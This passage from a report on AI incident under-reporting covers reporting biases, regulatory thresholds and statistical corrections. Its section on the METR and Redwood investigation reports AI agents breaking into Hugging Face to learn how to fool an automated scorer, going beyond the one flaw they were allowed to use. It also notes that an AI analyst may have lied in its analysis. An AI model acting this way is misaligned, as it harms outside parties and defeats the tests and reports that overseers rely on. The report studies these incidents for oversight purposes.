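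The number of violations an AI company reports depends partly on how thoroughly it looks for them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, used several companies' published figures as rough indicators of how often AI goes wrong. (The lead author works for a company that insures AI.) They warn that a company with better detection tools will report more violations even if its users behave no worse. Anthropic, for example, reported no child-abuse material to the US national centre that collects such reports in 2023, but this does not mean that nobody tried to produce any. A change of policy can also inflate the figures. OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links in 2024 when it dropped the feature that made them discoverable. Trout and colleagues had to exclude these removals, which made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that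 year.

People complain only if they know that something went wrong and know where to report it. Even for ordinary consumer fraud, only 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, according to Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021). A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was used. Dixon and Frase (2024) write in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

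Incident counts also change with public interest. When AI attracts attention, people report more incidents, but as it becomes routine, a similar failure is less likely to make the news. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is now much stronger. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Recorded incidents per dollar therefore fell by about 91%. AI may have become much safer to use, but the figures would be the same if it were just as dangerous as before and the reporting rate had fallen to less than a tenth of its earlier level.

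Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention to the subject by also counting posts that discussed such behaviour. These posts rose only 1.7-fold over the period, while the monthly number of incidents they found rose 4.9-fold. More discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase, although wider use of AI agents might explain much of the rest.

### Measurements of what is missing

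Allmendinger and colleagues took 9,001 incidents from three public databases and checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that kind of harm. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misstatements. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in 18,229 company filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

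In 950 of these 1,901 cases (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind an incident in which Gemini told a student to die. They did not cover the type of harm done when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

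Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings once it can cost them money. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, but nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. The pattern also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its harms to society. The overall share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but disclosure of harms to society has barely changed.

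In their filings, the companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is not the reporting rate for AI incidents, because the law requires companies to disclose only material risks, and a misleading picture in Google's search results is not material to a company of Alphabet's size. The study also started from incidents that were already public, so it cannot show how many never became public.

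Medical devices are a better test because their manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports in the agency's database about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases (25%), but 148 reports (34.5%) contained too little information to tell, even though the incidents had been detected and disclosed. Counting the unclear cases as well would raise the share to 60%.

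In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. The hundreds of other devices may have worked well, but more likely many of their failures went unreported or unnoticed.

Researchers have measured the under-reporting of drug reactions directly. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions doctors and others had reported with those researchers found by other means, such as monitoring patients closely. The median share of reactions left unreported was 94%, or about one report for every 17 reactions. In the middle half of the studies, the share ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about one report for every six reactions to one for every 50.

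Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where a median of 80% went unreported, compared with 95% for all reactions. But in the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Even a reporting system that has existed for decades may therefore miss the worst cases.

Nobody knows reliably what share of AI incidents is reported, because nobody has an independent count of all incidents, reported or not. The closest is a tally in TechRadar's opinion piece, whose writer says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents between July and October 2026 and puts the real number at over 80. He does not list the cases, and one disclosure can cover several incidents, so a reporting rate calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

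The 94% figure for drugs can't be used for AI, because a prescription names the product and a doctor usually sees the patient again. Many people harmed by AI have neither advantage, so under-reporting may be worse for unfair credit decisions. It is probably less severe for large break-ins, whose victims have their own security teams.

### Required reports that still mislead

Mandatory reporting does not fix these problems if some companies learn about more incidents than others. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or advanced driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact.

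By mid-May 2022, carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and these cars send crash data to the company over mobile networks. Other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them, so a carmaker could reduce its count by collecting less data. NHTSA warned that the differences in car numbers and data collection made the counts unsuitable for comparing manufacturers.

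Even Tesla's data have large gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that the company mostly received data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A car can injure a pedestrian without setting them off, so Tesla's system could miss a crash that NHTSA's order required it to report.

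An amendment to NHTSA's reporting rules took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports after that date would not show that the systems had become safer.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, had full information about its worst crash but left the most important part out of its first reports to NHTSA. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The reports described the collision but did not mention the dragging.

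Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played a video for officials and relied on it to show what had happened without explaining it, but connection problems interrupted it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Investigators had the company's emails and could interview its staff, but it was still hard to agree on how deliberate the omission had been.

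Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which were small sums for a company backed by General Motors. The state's motor vehicle department hurt Cruise far more when it suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

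### Reasons to report and reasons to stay silent

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it, and may lose customers. Trout and colleagues write that concern for reputation discourages businesses from disclosing failures of the AI they use, and that the true number of these failures is unknown. For example, if an AI agent sends a client the wrong invoice, the business can apologise, refund the money and tell nobody else.

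Selling shares to the public gives a company reasons both to disclose problems and to withhold them. Bad news before the sale lowers the price, but investors can later sue over misleading statements. In the data used by Allmendinger and colleagues, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but the study left OpenAI out because it was privately held. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to disclose its material risks, but its disclosures would probably still omit harms that cost it no money. Disclosure may also benefit a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk.

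A company has less to gain from staying silent about an incident when someone else already knows about it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the day after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. A company faces no such pressure over an incident that appears only in its own logs, so public disclosures probably over-represent incidents with an outside victim.

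Companies can also earn credit by volunteering information. METR praised OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent" by letting outsiders investigate the breach. This kind of goodwill encourages openness, but it can influence the investigators too. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. (Legal protection for companies that report is a separate incentive, which a later section covers.)

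### The limits on METR and Redwood

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the breach, but set the limits of the investigation itself. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local reports that it had detected irregular activity in May. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation and its planned fixes.

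The investigators therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. They recorded that the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July and that OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. The company found that agents could gain administrator access to the software store, and it paused some evaluations. On 7 July it allowed experiments to restart, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI conceded in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but nobody outside the company has been able to check what its staff knew at the time.

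Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that the investigators had pointed out. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

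The investigators had far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis, and METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

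Still, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, enough to correct the public account of the attack. OpenAI had said that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They also estimated that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI's report did not include the prompt its researchers had used, but METR was able to report that the agents had been instructed to use only one specified flaw.

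METR has since argued for broader investigations. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders could then choose which questions to ask about the agents, but they would still need the company's internal messages or interviews with its staff to find out who saw the warnings and why the experiments restarted.

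## How missing reports distort review thresholds

Suppose that a regulator reviews any AI developer about which it receives 15 or more incident reports in a year. Developer A has 40 incidents in an average year, and half of them reach the regulator. Developer B has 100, and a tenth of them do. The number of reports to expect is

expected reports = incidents × reporting rate,

which gives 20 for A and 10 for B. Actual counts vary by chance. If the incidents are independent of each other, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and A reaches 15 reports in about 90% of years and B in about 8%. The regulator nearly always reviews the more candid developer and rarely the one with more incidents.

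*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) builds a statistical model on the same idea. It treats the true count as an unseen Poisson variable and the recorded count as a random selection from it. A regulator that sees only the recorded count can't work out the true one. Ten reports could come from 20 incidents with half reported, from 100 with a tenth reported, or from 1,000 with one in 100 reported. According to *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019), telling these cases apart requires some observations of the true count.

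A different cutoff would not put the two developers in the right order. With a cutoff of five reports, the regulator would review A almost every year and B in 97% of years. The regulator would catch B, but only because it would review almost every developer.

A developer can expect a review once its number of real incidents reaches the cutoff divided by its reporting rate. This effective threshold is 30 incidents for A and 150 for B. If both developers reported a tenth of their incidents, it would be 150 for both, and the regulator could make up for the missing reports by lowering the cutoff. Unequal reporting is therefore a bigger problem for ranking developers than low reporting.

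The rule also gives A an incentive to report fewer incidents. A could halve its expected count by preventing half its incidents or by reporting a quarter of them instead of half. The regulator would see the same fall either way, and reporting less is cheaper.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, found the same distortion using real reporting rates. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá that showed how many residents of each district had been victims of crime and how many victims had told the police. They used these rates to simulate six years of crime, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a prediction model on the rest. Each day, the model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime for police patrols.

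In Usaquén, the district with the highest share of victims (18%), only 13% of victims reported the crime, and the model chose about a fifth as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it chose 26% too many. A square in another low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy for the model to choose it. When Akpinar and colleagues trained the same model on all crimes, reported or not, it chose about the right number of squares everywhere, so the missing reports caused the error.

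People may also fail to allow for different reporting rates. An experiment registered as *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* tests this by paying volunteers to patrol whichever of two neighbourhoods has more crime, including unreported crime.

### Publicity and usage

The share of a single developer's incidents that get reported can change over time, which makes any trigger based on a rise in reports unreliable. Suppose that 200 chatbot incidents happen each quarter, a regulator hears about 50 of them, and it opens a review if reports rise by half. A chatbot's role in a death then makes the news. More people recognise similar episodes and learn where to report them, so the reporting rate rises from 25% to 50%. The regulator receives about 100 reports and opens a review, although the chatbots are no more dangerous than before.

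Reviewers can still learn from the extra reports, because they describe real incidents. But if the company updated its chatbot that month, reviewers may wrongly blame the update for the increase. Missing a real rise in incidents is more dangerous. If public interest fades and the reporting rate falls back to 25%, incidents could double to 400 a quarter while the regulator still receives 100 reports, and the trigger would not fire.

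The break-ins by Claude models show how much such counts depend on when people start looking. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. A count by disclosure date shows no break-ins in the first half of 2026 and four in the third quarter, but one had happened in January and another in April. A regulator can avoid this error by counting incidents by the date they happened, though recent months will then look safer than they were because many incidents from those months have yet to be found.

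Growing use of AI also raises the number of incidents, so it makes sense to divide by usage. This leaves the reporting rate in the result:

reports / usage = (incidents / usage) × reporting rate.

Suppose developer A has 10 million users and developer B has 25 million. Each then has four incidents per million users, but the regulator receives two reports per million for A and 0.4 for B. A looks five times as dangerous as B even though they are equally safe.

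The same difficulty affects estimates for the whole industry. Trout and colleagues combined four measures of AI incidents and five of usage, and found that incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They repeated the calculation with one or two measures left out, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is good evidence that no single measure produced the result, but weaker evidence that AI became safer, because a fall in reporting across most of the incident measures could lower the ratio even with one or two left out.

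Both rates fell, but by very different amounts. The 91% fall in press-reported incidents per dollar spent on AI models, mentioned in the previous section, works out at about 70% a year. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because these figures measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if journalists cover a shrinking share of AI failures while OpenAI's software detects a growing share of violations.

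### Scores trained on reviewed cases

A company's own triggers can go wrong in a similar way because its reviewers learn the truth only about the cases they open. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors have known a version of it as verification bias since at least the 1980s. If they confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for further testing, they can misjudge how accurate the original test is.

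Suppose a company has 100 incidents, 60 involving violent language and 40 in which an agent quietly altered records. Its risk score sends 54 of the violent-language cases to reviewers but only two of the altered-record cases. The company then retrains the score on its incident records.

If it treats every unopened case as harmless, 38 of the 40 quiet incidents go into the training data labelled harmless, and the new score will probably rank such cases even lower. If it leaves the unopened cases out, the score is trained on only two quiet incidents and must extrapolate to the rest. The extrapolation might be right, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess how accurate people or software are on cases without known outcomes.

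The company's records show that the score caught all 56 known incidents, but its real recall is 56%. Collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the error, because after ten such rounds the company would have 540 violent incidents on record and 20 quiet ones. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

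Acting on a case can also hide its outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients, for whom treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever observe a recovery. Similarly, if a reviewer stops an agent mid-task, the company may never know whether the agent would have done damage. A score trained to predict actual damage could then rate the kinds of cases reviewers found most alarming as harmless.

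### The feedback loop

The error can persist or grow if a company also uses its records to decide where to look next. Suppose its chatbot and coding agent cause incidents equally often.

1. By chance, the company's records contain 60 chatbot incidents and 40 from the coding agent.
2. It therefore gives the chatbot 60% of its reviewers' time.
3. Reviewers find the same number of incidents per hour in both products, so about 60% of the new incidents come from the chatbot.
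4. The company adds these to its records, which still show a split of about 60 to 40.
5. It uses the records to plan the next month, and the original split seems to have been correct.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district, and the mix of colours is the police's estimate of where crime happens. Every day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

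If crime is equally common in two districts, the mix of colours settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If there are 60 of one colour and 40 of the other, the first colour most likely ends up with between 50% and 70% of the balls. The police don't learn in either case that the districts have the same crime rate.

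If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, but only in the very long run. From an even start, the second district's balls in the urn would have to increase about 2,000-fold before they outnumbered the first district's by two to one. The feedback loop is much faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using data on drug use in two areas of Oakland, removing 1% of the balls each day. The area with more drug crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

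Some differences between AI incidents and this model are encouraging. A crime that no officer sees may leave no record, but an AI company can keep its transcripts and search them again with a better tool, as Anthropic did. Review can also make a product safer, whereas patrols in the urn model do not affect crime. If engineers fix each flaw that reviewers find in the chatbot, its incidents become rarer, and reviewers who follow the records gradually shift their attention elsewhere.

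AI incidents differ from the urn model in two other ways that make the problem worse. The urn starts with at least one ball of each colour, but a new kind of AI incident has no past cases, so a company that looks only where it has found incidents before would never look for it. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they occur, and warn that their analysis gets harder without this assumption. The assumption describes AI incidents poorly, for the reasons in the previous section.

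### Behaviour around a known threshold

In the examples so far, nobody has changed their reporting to avoid a review. A company that knows the threshold can do so in three main ways.

A company can stay below a threshold based on harm by splitting one case into several incidents. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so a company could describe a flaw that seriously injured 60 people as three incidents with 20 victims each. If the threshold is instead based on the number of reports, companies have a reason to combine several incidents in one report.

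The company can also reclassify a case, for example by rating its severity 3 when a review starts at 4. Or it can delay a report. If a review starts at 15 reports in a calendar year and the company has made 14 by mid-December, it may find reasons to keep investigating the next incident until January.

People in other regulated fields do avoid or discourage reports. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is a federal crime called structuring. In policing, Akpinar and colleagues note documented cases in which officers discouraged victims from filing complaints to keep serious crime figures down. These examples show that the temptation is real, but not how often AI companies give in to it.

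One way to check whether firms are adjusting their reports to stay below a threshold is to look for bunching, which means unusually many cases just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. The EU's rules for financial firms, for instance, include a threshold of 24 hours of disruption. If many failures were reported as lasting 23 hours and hardly any as lasting 25, firms might be recording the end of disruptions too early. They might also be working harder to restore service as the deadline approaches, which a regulator would want, so someone would have to examine individual cases.

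Outsiders cannot run this test on California's rule because the state keeps developers' reports confidential. Developers also do not have to report cases that fall just short of the threshold, so even the regulator would need access to companies' internal records to see whether cases pile up there.

Bunching would also undermine a promising way to measure how much human review helps. Srivastava and Sah suggest comparing cases just above and just below the score at which review is required. A case that scores 0.61 should be much like one that scores 0.59, so any difference in harm would mostly be due to the review. But if employees lower the scores of awkward cases to 0.59, the two groups will no longer be alike.

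### Conclusions without a known reporting rate

Incomplete reports still rule out some answers. Srivastava and Sah propose using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to find the full range of answers that remain possible given the missing cases.

Suppose that 100 incidents happen, 80 are reported, and 20 of those 80 are severe. If none of the 20 unreported incidents is severe, the severe share of all incidents is 20%. If all of them are, it is 40%. The true share must lie between these figures. In general, if *s* is the severe share of reported incidents and *ρ* is the share of incidents that go unreported, the bounds are

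(1 − *ρ*)*s* and (1 − *ρ*)*s* + *ρ*.

The distance between them is exactly *ρ*. The table keeps *s* at 25%.

| Incidents unreported | Lowest possible severe share | Highest possible severe share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 29% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 94% | 1.5% | 95.5% |

The last row uses the median share of drug reactions that go unreported. With that much missing, we can learn almost nothing from the reports about how common severe incidents are. Receiving more reports at the same reporting rate would not help, because the same share of incidents would still be missing.

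The formula needs a value for *ρ*, or at least an upper limit. A regulator that has neither can calculate how much the reporting rates would have to differ to reverse its conclusion. Developer A has 20 expected reports and B has 10, so B has more incidents only if A's reporting rate is more than twice B's. In the example, A's rate is five times B's. A regulator may not know either rate, but it may know enough about the two companies' monitoring to judge whether a twofold difference is plausible.

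Similar reasoning shows how little a company can learn about recall from reviewed cases alone. In the example near the start of this report, reviewers read 239 of 10,000 cases and confirmed 40 incidents. If none of the other 9,761 cases was real, recall was 100%. If all of them were, it was 0.4%. Nobody would believe the lower figure, but ruling it out takes evidence about cases that the trigger did not select. (The next section covers ways to get that evidence.)

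### Severe events that are hard to miss

Reporting bias has little effect on which developers are reviewed when the trigger counts only the most severe incidents and nearly all of those are reported. Suppose that a tenth of each developer's incidents are severe, four a year for A and ten for B, and that 95% of each company's severe incidents are reported. If the regulator reviews any developer with at least seven severe reports, it reviews B in about 84% of years and A in about 9%. It now usually picks the right company, even though it still hears about only a small share of B's milder incidents.

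But even severe incidents can go unreported. In US survey figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite, the police learn of 63% of robberies and 38% of simple assaults, but only 25% of rapes and other sexual assaults. Reporting is most likely to be nearly complete when someone outside the company notices the harm, can tell that AI was involved and has a reason to speak up. Within days, Hugging Face had noticed the harm and had a reason to speak up, but it took OpenAI's own investigation to identify the attacker. If a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the authorities will record the death, but they may not learn about the chatbot unless a relative opens the chat history.

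## Measuring and correcting reporting bias

A company can estimate how many incidents its trigger misses by having people read some of the cases it didn't flag. A regulator usually can't do this because it sees only the reports that reach it, but it can learn something about unreported incidents from how those reports overlap and which kinds of harm they describe. Statisticians developed methods for this in other fields, for example to count war deaths and detect drug side effects. These methods all rest on assumptions that may be wrong for AI incidents, so regulators also need better reports.

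### Random audits below the cutoff

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 cases that its trigger did not select. People review 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no real incidents. By the rule of three, up to one case in 1,000 could still be a real incident, so the trigger may have missed up to about 1,000 incidents. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 30,000 reviews, again with no incidents found, which would cost $1.5 million at $50 each.

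The company can learn more from 3,000 audits by auditing a larger share of the cases where incidents are more likely. Suppose 10,000 of the cases scored just below the cutoff and the other 990,000 scored much lower. The company audits 500 of the near-cutoff cases (one in 20) and 2,500 of the low-scoring ones (one in 396). Reviewers find eight incidents, all of them near the cutoff.

To estimate the total, the company weights each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. If case *i* had a chance *π*ᵢ of being in the sample, then

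missed incidents ≈ sum of 1/*π*ᵢ over the incidents found.

Each of the eight incidents had a one-in-20 chance of being sampled, so each represents 20 incidents, which gives an estimate of 160 incidents that the trigger missed. If the trigger had caught 240 others, its recall would be about 240 out of 400, or 60%. A sample of 3,000 cases drawn with equal probability would have contained none of those 160 incidents about 62% of the time.

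The estimate still depends heavily on the low-scoring cases. One incident found among them would have added 396 to it, and by the rule of three they could include almost 1,200 incidents. Auditing only near the cutoff to save money would be a mistake, because a scoring model can give very low scores to a whole kind of incident that it was never trained to recognise.

This method assumes that every case has a known chance of selection and that reviewers recognise the incidents they read. Either assumption can fail. A case missing from the records can't be selected, so no weighting of the results of Anthropic's first search, for example, could have allowed for the January break-in that the search missed. If reviewers miss 30% of the incidents they read, as radiologists did with rare cancers, the eight findings imply about 11 incidents in the sample and about 230 missed overall.

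### Planted cases

Finding even a few real incidents takes many audits, so a company may prefer to plant artificial ones. If the company adds the planted cases to its logs before screening, they can test both the trigger and the reviewers. If the trigger selects 90 of 100 planted cases, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 95%.

This figure applies only to the kinds of case the company planted. The score in the previous section caught 90% of incidents involving violent language, but only 5% of those where an agent quietly altered records. A company that planted only violent language would measure a recall of 90%, although the real figure was 56%. Planting 50 cases of each kind would give 47.5%, which is also wrong because 60% of the real incidents involved violent language. The company can't learn the real mix from planted cases, so it has to estimate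 it from audits.

The invented cases must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If the people who wrote the rules also invent the cases, they will tend to include the signs that trigger the rules.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging some and checking how many in a later catch have tags. For AI incidents, the inputs are two lists and the number of incidents that appear on both.

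Suppose that one source lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 are on both. The second source caught 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, its 40 are a fifth of the total, which is therefore

60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

Together the two sources recorded 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 incidents, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 unrecorded. Because the overlap is so small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If nine incidents had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 267, and with 15 it would be 160.

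The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists that copy from each other or draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. If shared coverage had raised the overlap to 24, the estimate would fall to 100, even though the number of incidents had not changed. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so comparing these two would probably underestimate the total.

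Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. The OECD's monitor sometimes records composite stories, and the AI Incident Database sometimes puts closely related events under one title. If an analyst mistakes four of the 12 shared incidents for separate events, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises to 300. Studies of war casualties match people's identities across several sources, as *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) explains, but many AI incidents have no named victim.

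Researchers can partly correct for dependence between sources. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) sorts incidents into hidden classes to account for factors, such as bad weather or a high death toll, that affect several sources at once. It estimates that the records include 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, because incidents with more deaths are more likely to be recorded. Some dependence may remain after this correction.

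No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of getting on either list, such as an unfair credit decision that the applicant never questioned. A regulator could make the two lists more independent of each other by using companies' reports for one and complaints from the public for the other. California's emergency office receives both, but the state's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that there may be too few cases to match.

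### Duplicate reports

A single list can be enough to measure reporting bias if it records every report of the same event. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) used this to study how quickly city residents report problems such as fallen trees. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and any further reports before an inspector arrives show how readily people report it.

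Suppose that 100 problems each wait ten days between the first report and the inspection, and residents send in 200 further reports during those 1,000 days. The reporting rate is

200 / 1,000 = 0.2 reports per day,

so a new problem waits five days on average for its first report. If reports arrive at random at this rate, the chance that nobody reports a problem that lasts ten days is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%. The method therefore estimates how much goes unreported without needing an outside count of the problems.

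Liu and colleagues applied this method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York between 2017 and 2020. They estimated that a serious hazard from a tree in poor condition went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. To fit the data, they had to model about two-thirds of problems as getting no second report in the period, so the figures are more useful for comparing districts than for predicting how long one problem will go unreported.

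The city's parks department considered using the estimates to inspect more actively in districts with low reporting rates. An AI regulator could likewise examine more closely the products whose users seldom report problems, instead of waiting for them to reach the same number of reports as other products.

However, the method needs several people to come across the same incident and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say that it works for potholes but does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. They also suggest using it for software bugs, so it might work for a chatbot that gives thousands of users the same wrong phone number, but a harmful private conversation usually has only one witness. The method also fails if people stop reporting a problem once they see that someone else has, or if a campaign encourages many people to report the same one.

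### Disproportionate reporting

Drug regulators have long had to look for danger in reports that are voluntary and incomplete. They often use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix for all others. The same calculation works for AI systems if a database records the system and the type of harm in each report. Here is an invented example:

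| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other systems | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Self-harm makes up 10% of the reports about this chatbot and 2% of those about other systems. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 200) / (100 / 5,000) = 5.

The ratio is useful because a low reporting rate cancels out if it applies equally to every type of harm. Suppose that people report only a tenth of the chatbot's incidents. The 200 reports then come from 2,000 incidents, of which 200 involved self-harm, so the share is still 10%. The other systems can have a different reporting rate, because it cancels in the same way. We can therefore compare the kinds of harm that two developers cause even if, like those in the previous section, one reports half of its incidents and the other a tenth.

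The reporting rate does not cancel out if it differs for one type of harm on one system. Suppose self-harm is no more common with this chatbot than with others and accounts for four of its 200 reports. A news story then makes people five times as likely to report self-harm involving this chatbot. With 20 self-harm reports and 196 others, its ratio is now 4.6, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

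If people under-report self-harm to the same degree for all systems, the ratio barely changes, but there may be too few reports to use. If only a tenth of the self-harm reports were made, both for the chatbot and for the other systems, the ratio would be 5.4 but would be based on two reports about the chatbot.

Drug regulators guard against such small numbers by combining thresholds. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, one customary rule is to declare a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Another rule requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval with a lower end above 1. The chatbot easily meets both rules, with a chi-square of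 about 51 and an interval from 3.2 to 7.9.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that the choice of thresholds affects performance much more than the choice of statistic. If there are too many false signals, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports before raising the minimum ratio. A regulator that required a ratio of 3 might miss a real side effect that only doubles the risk.

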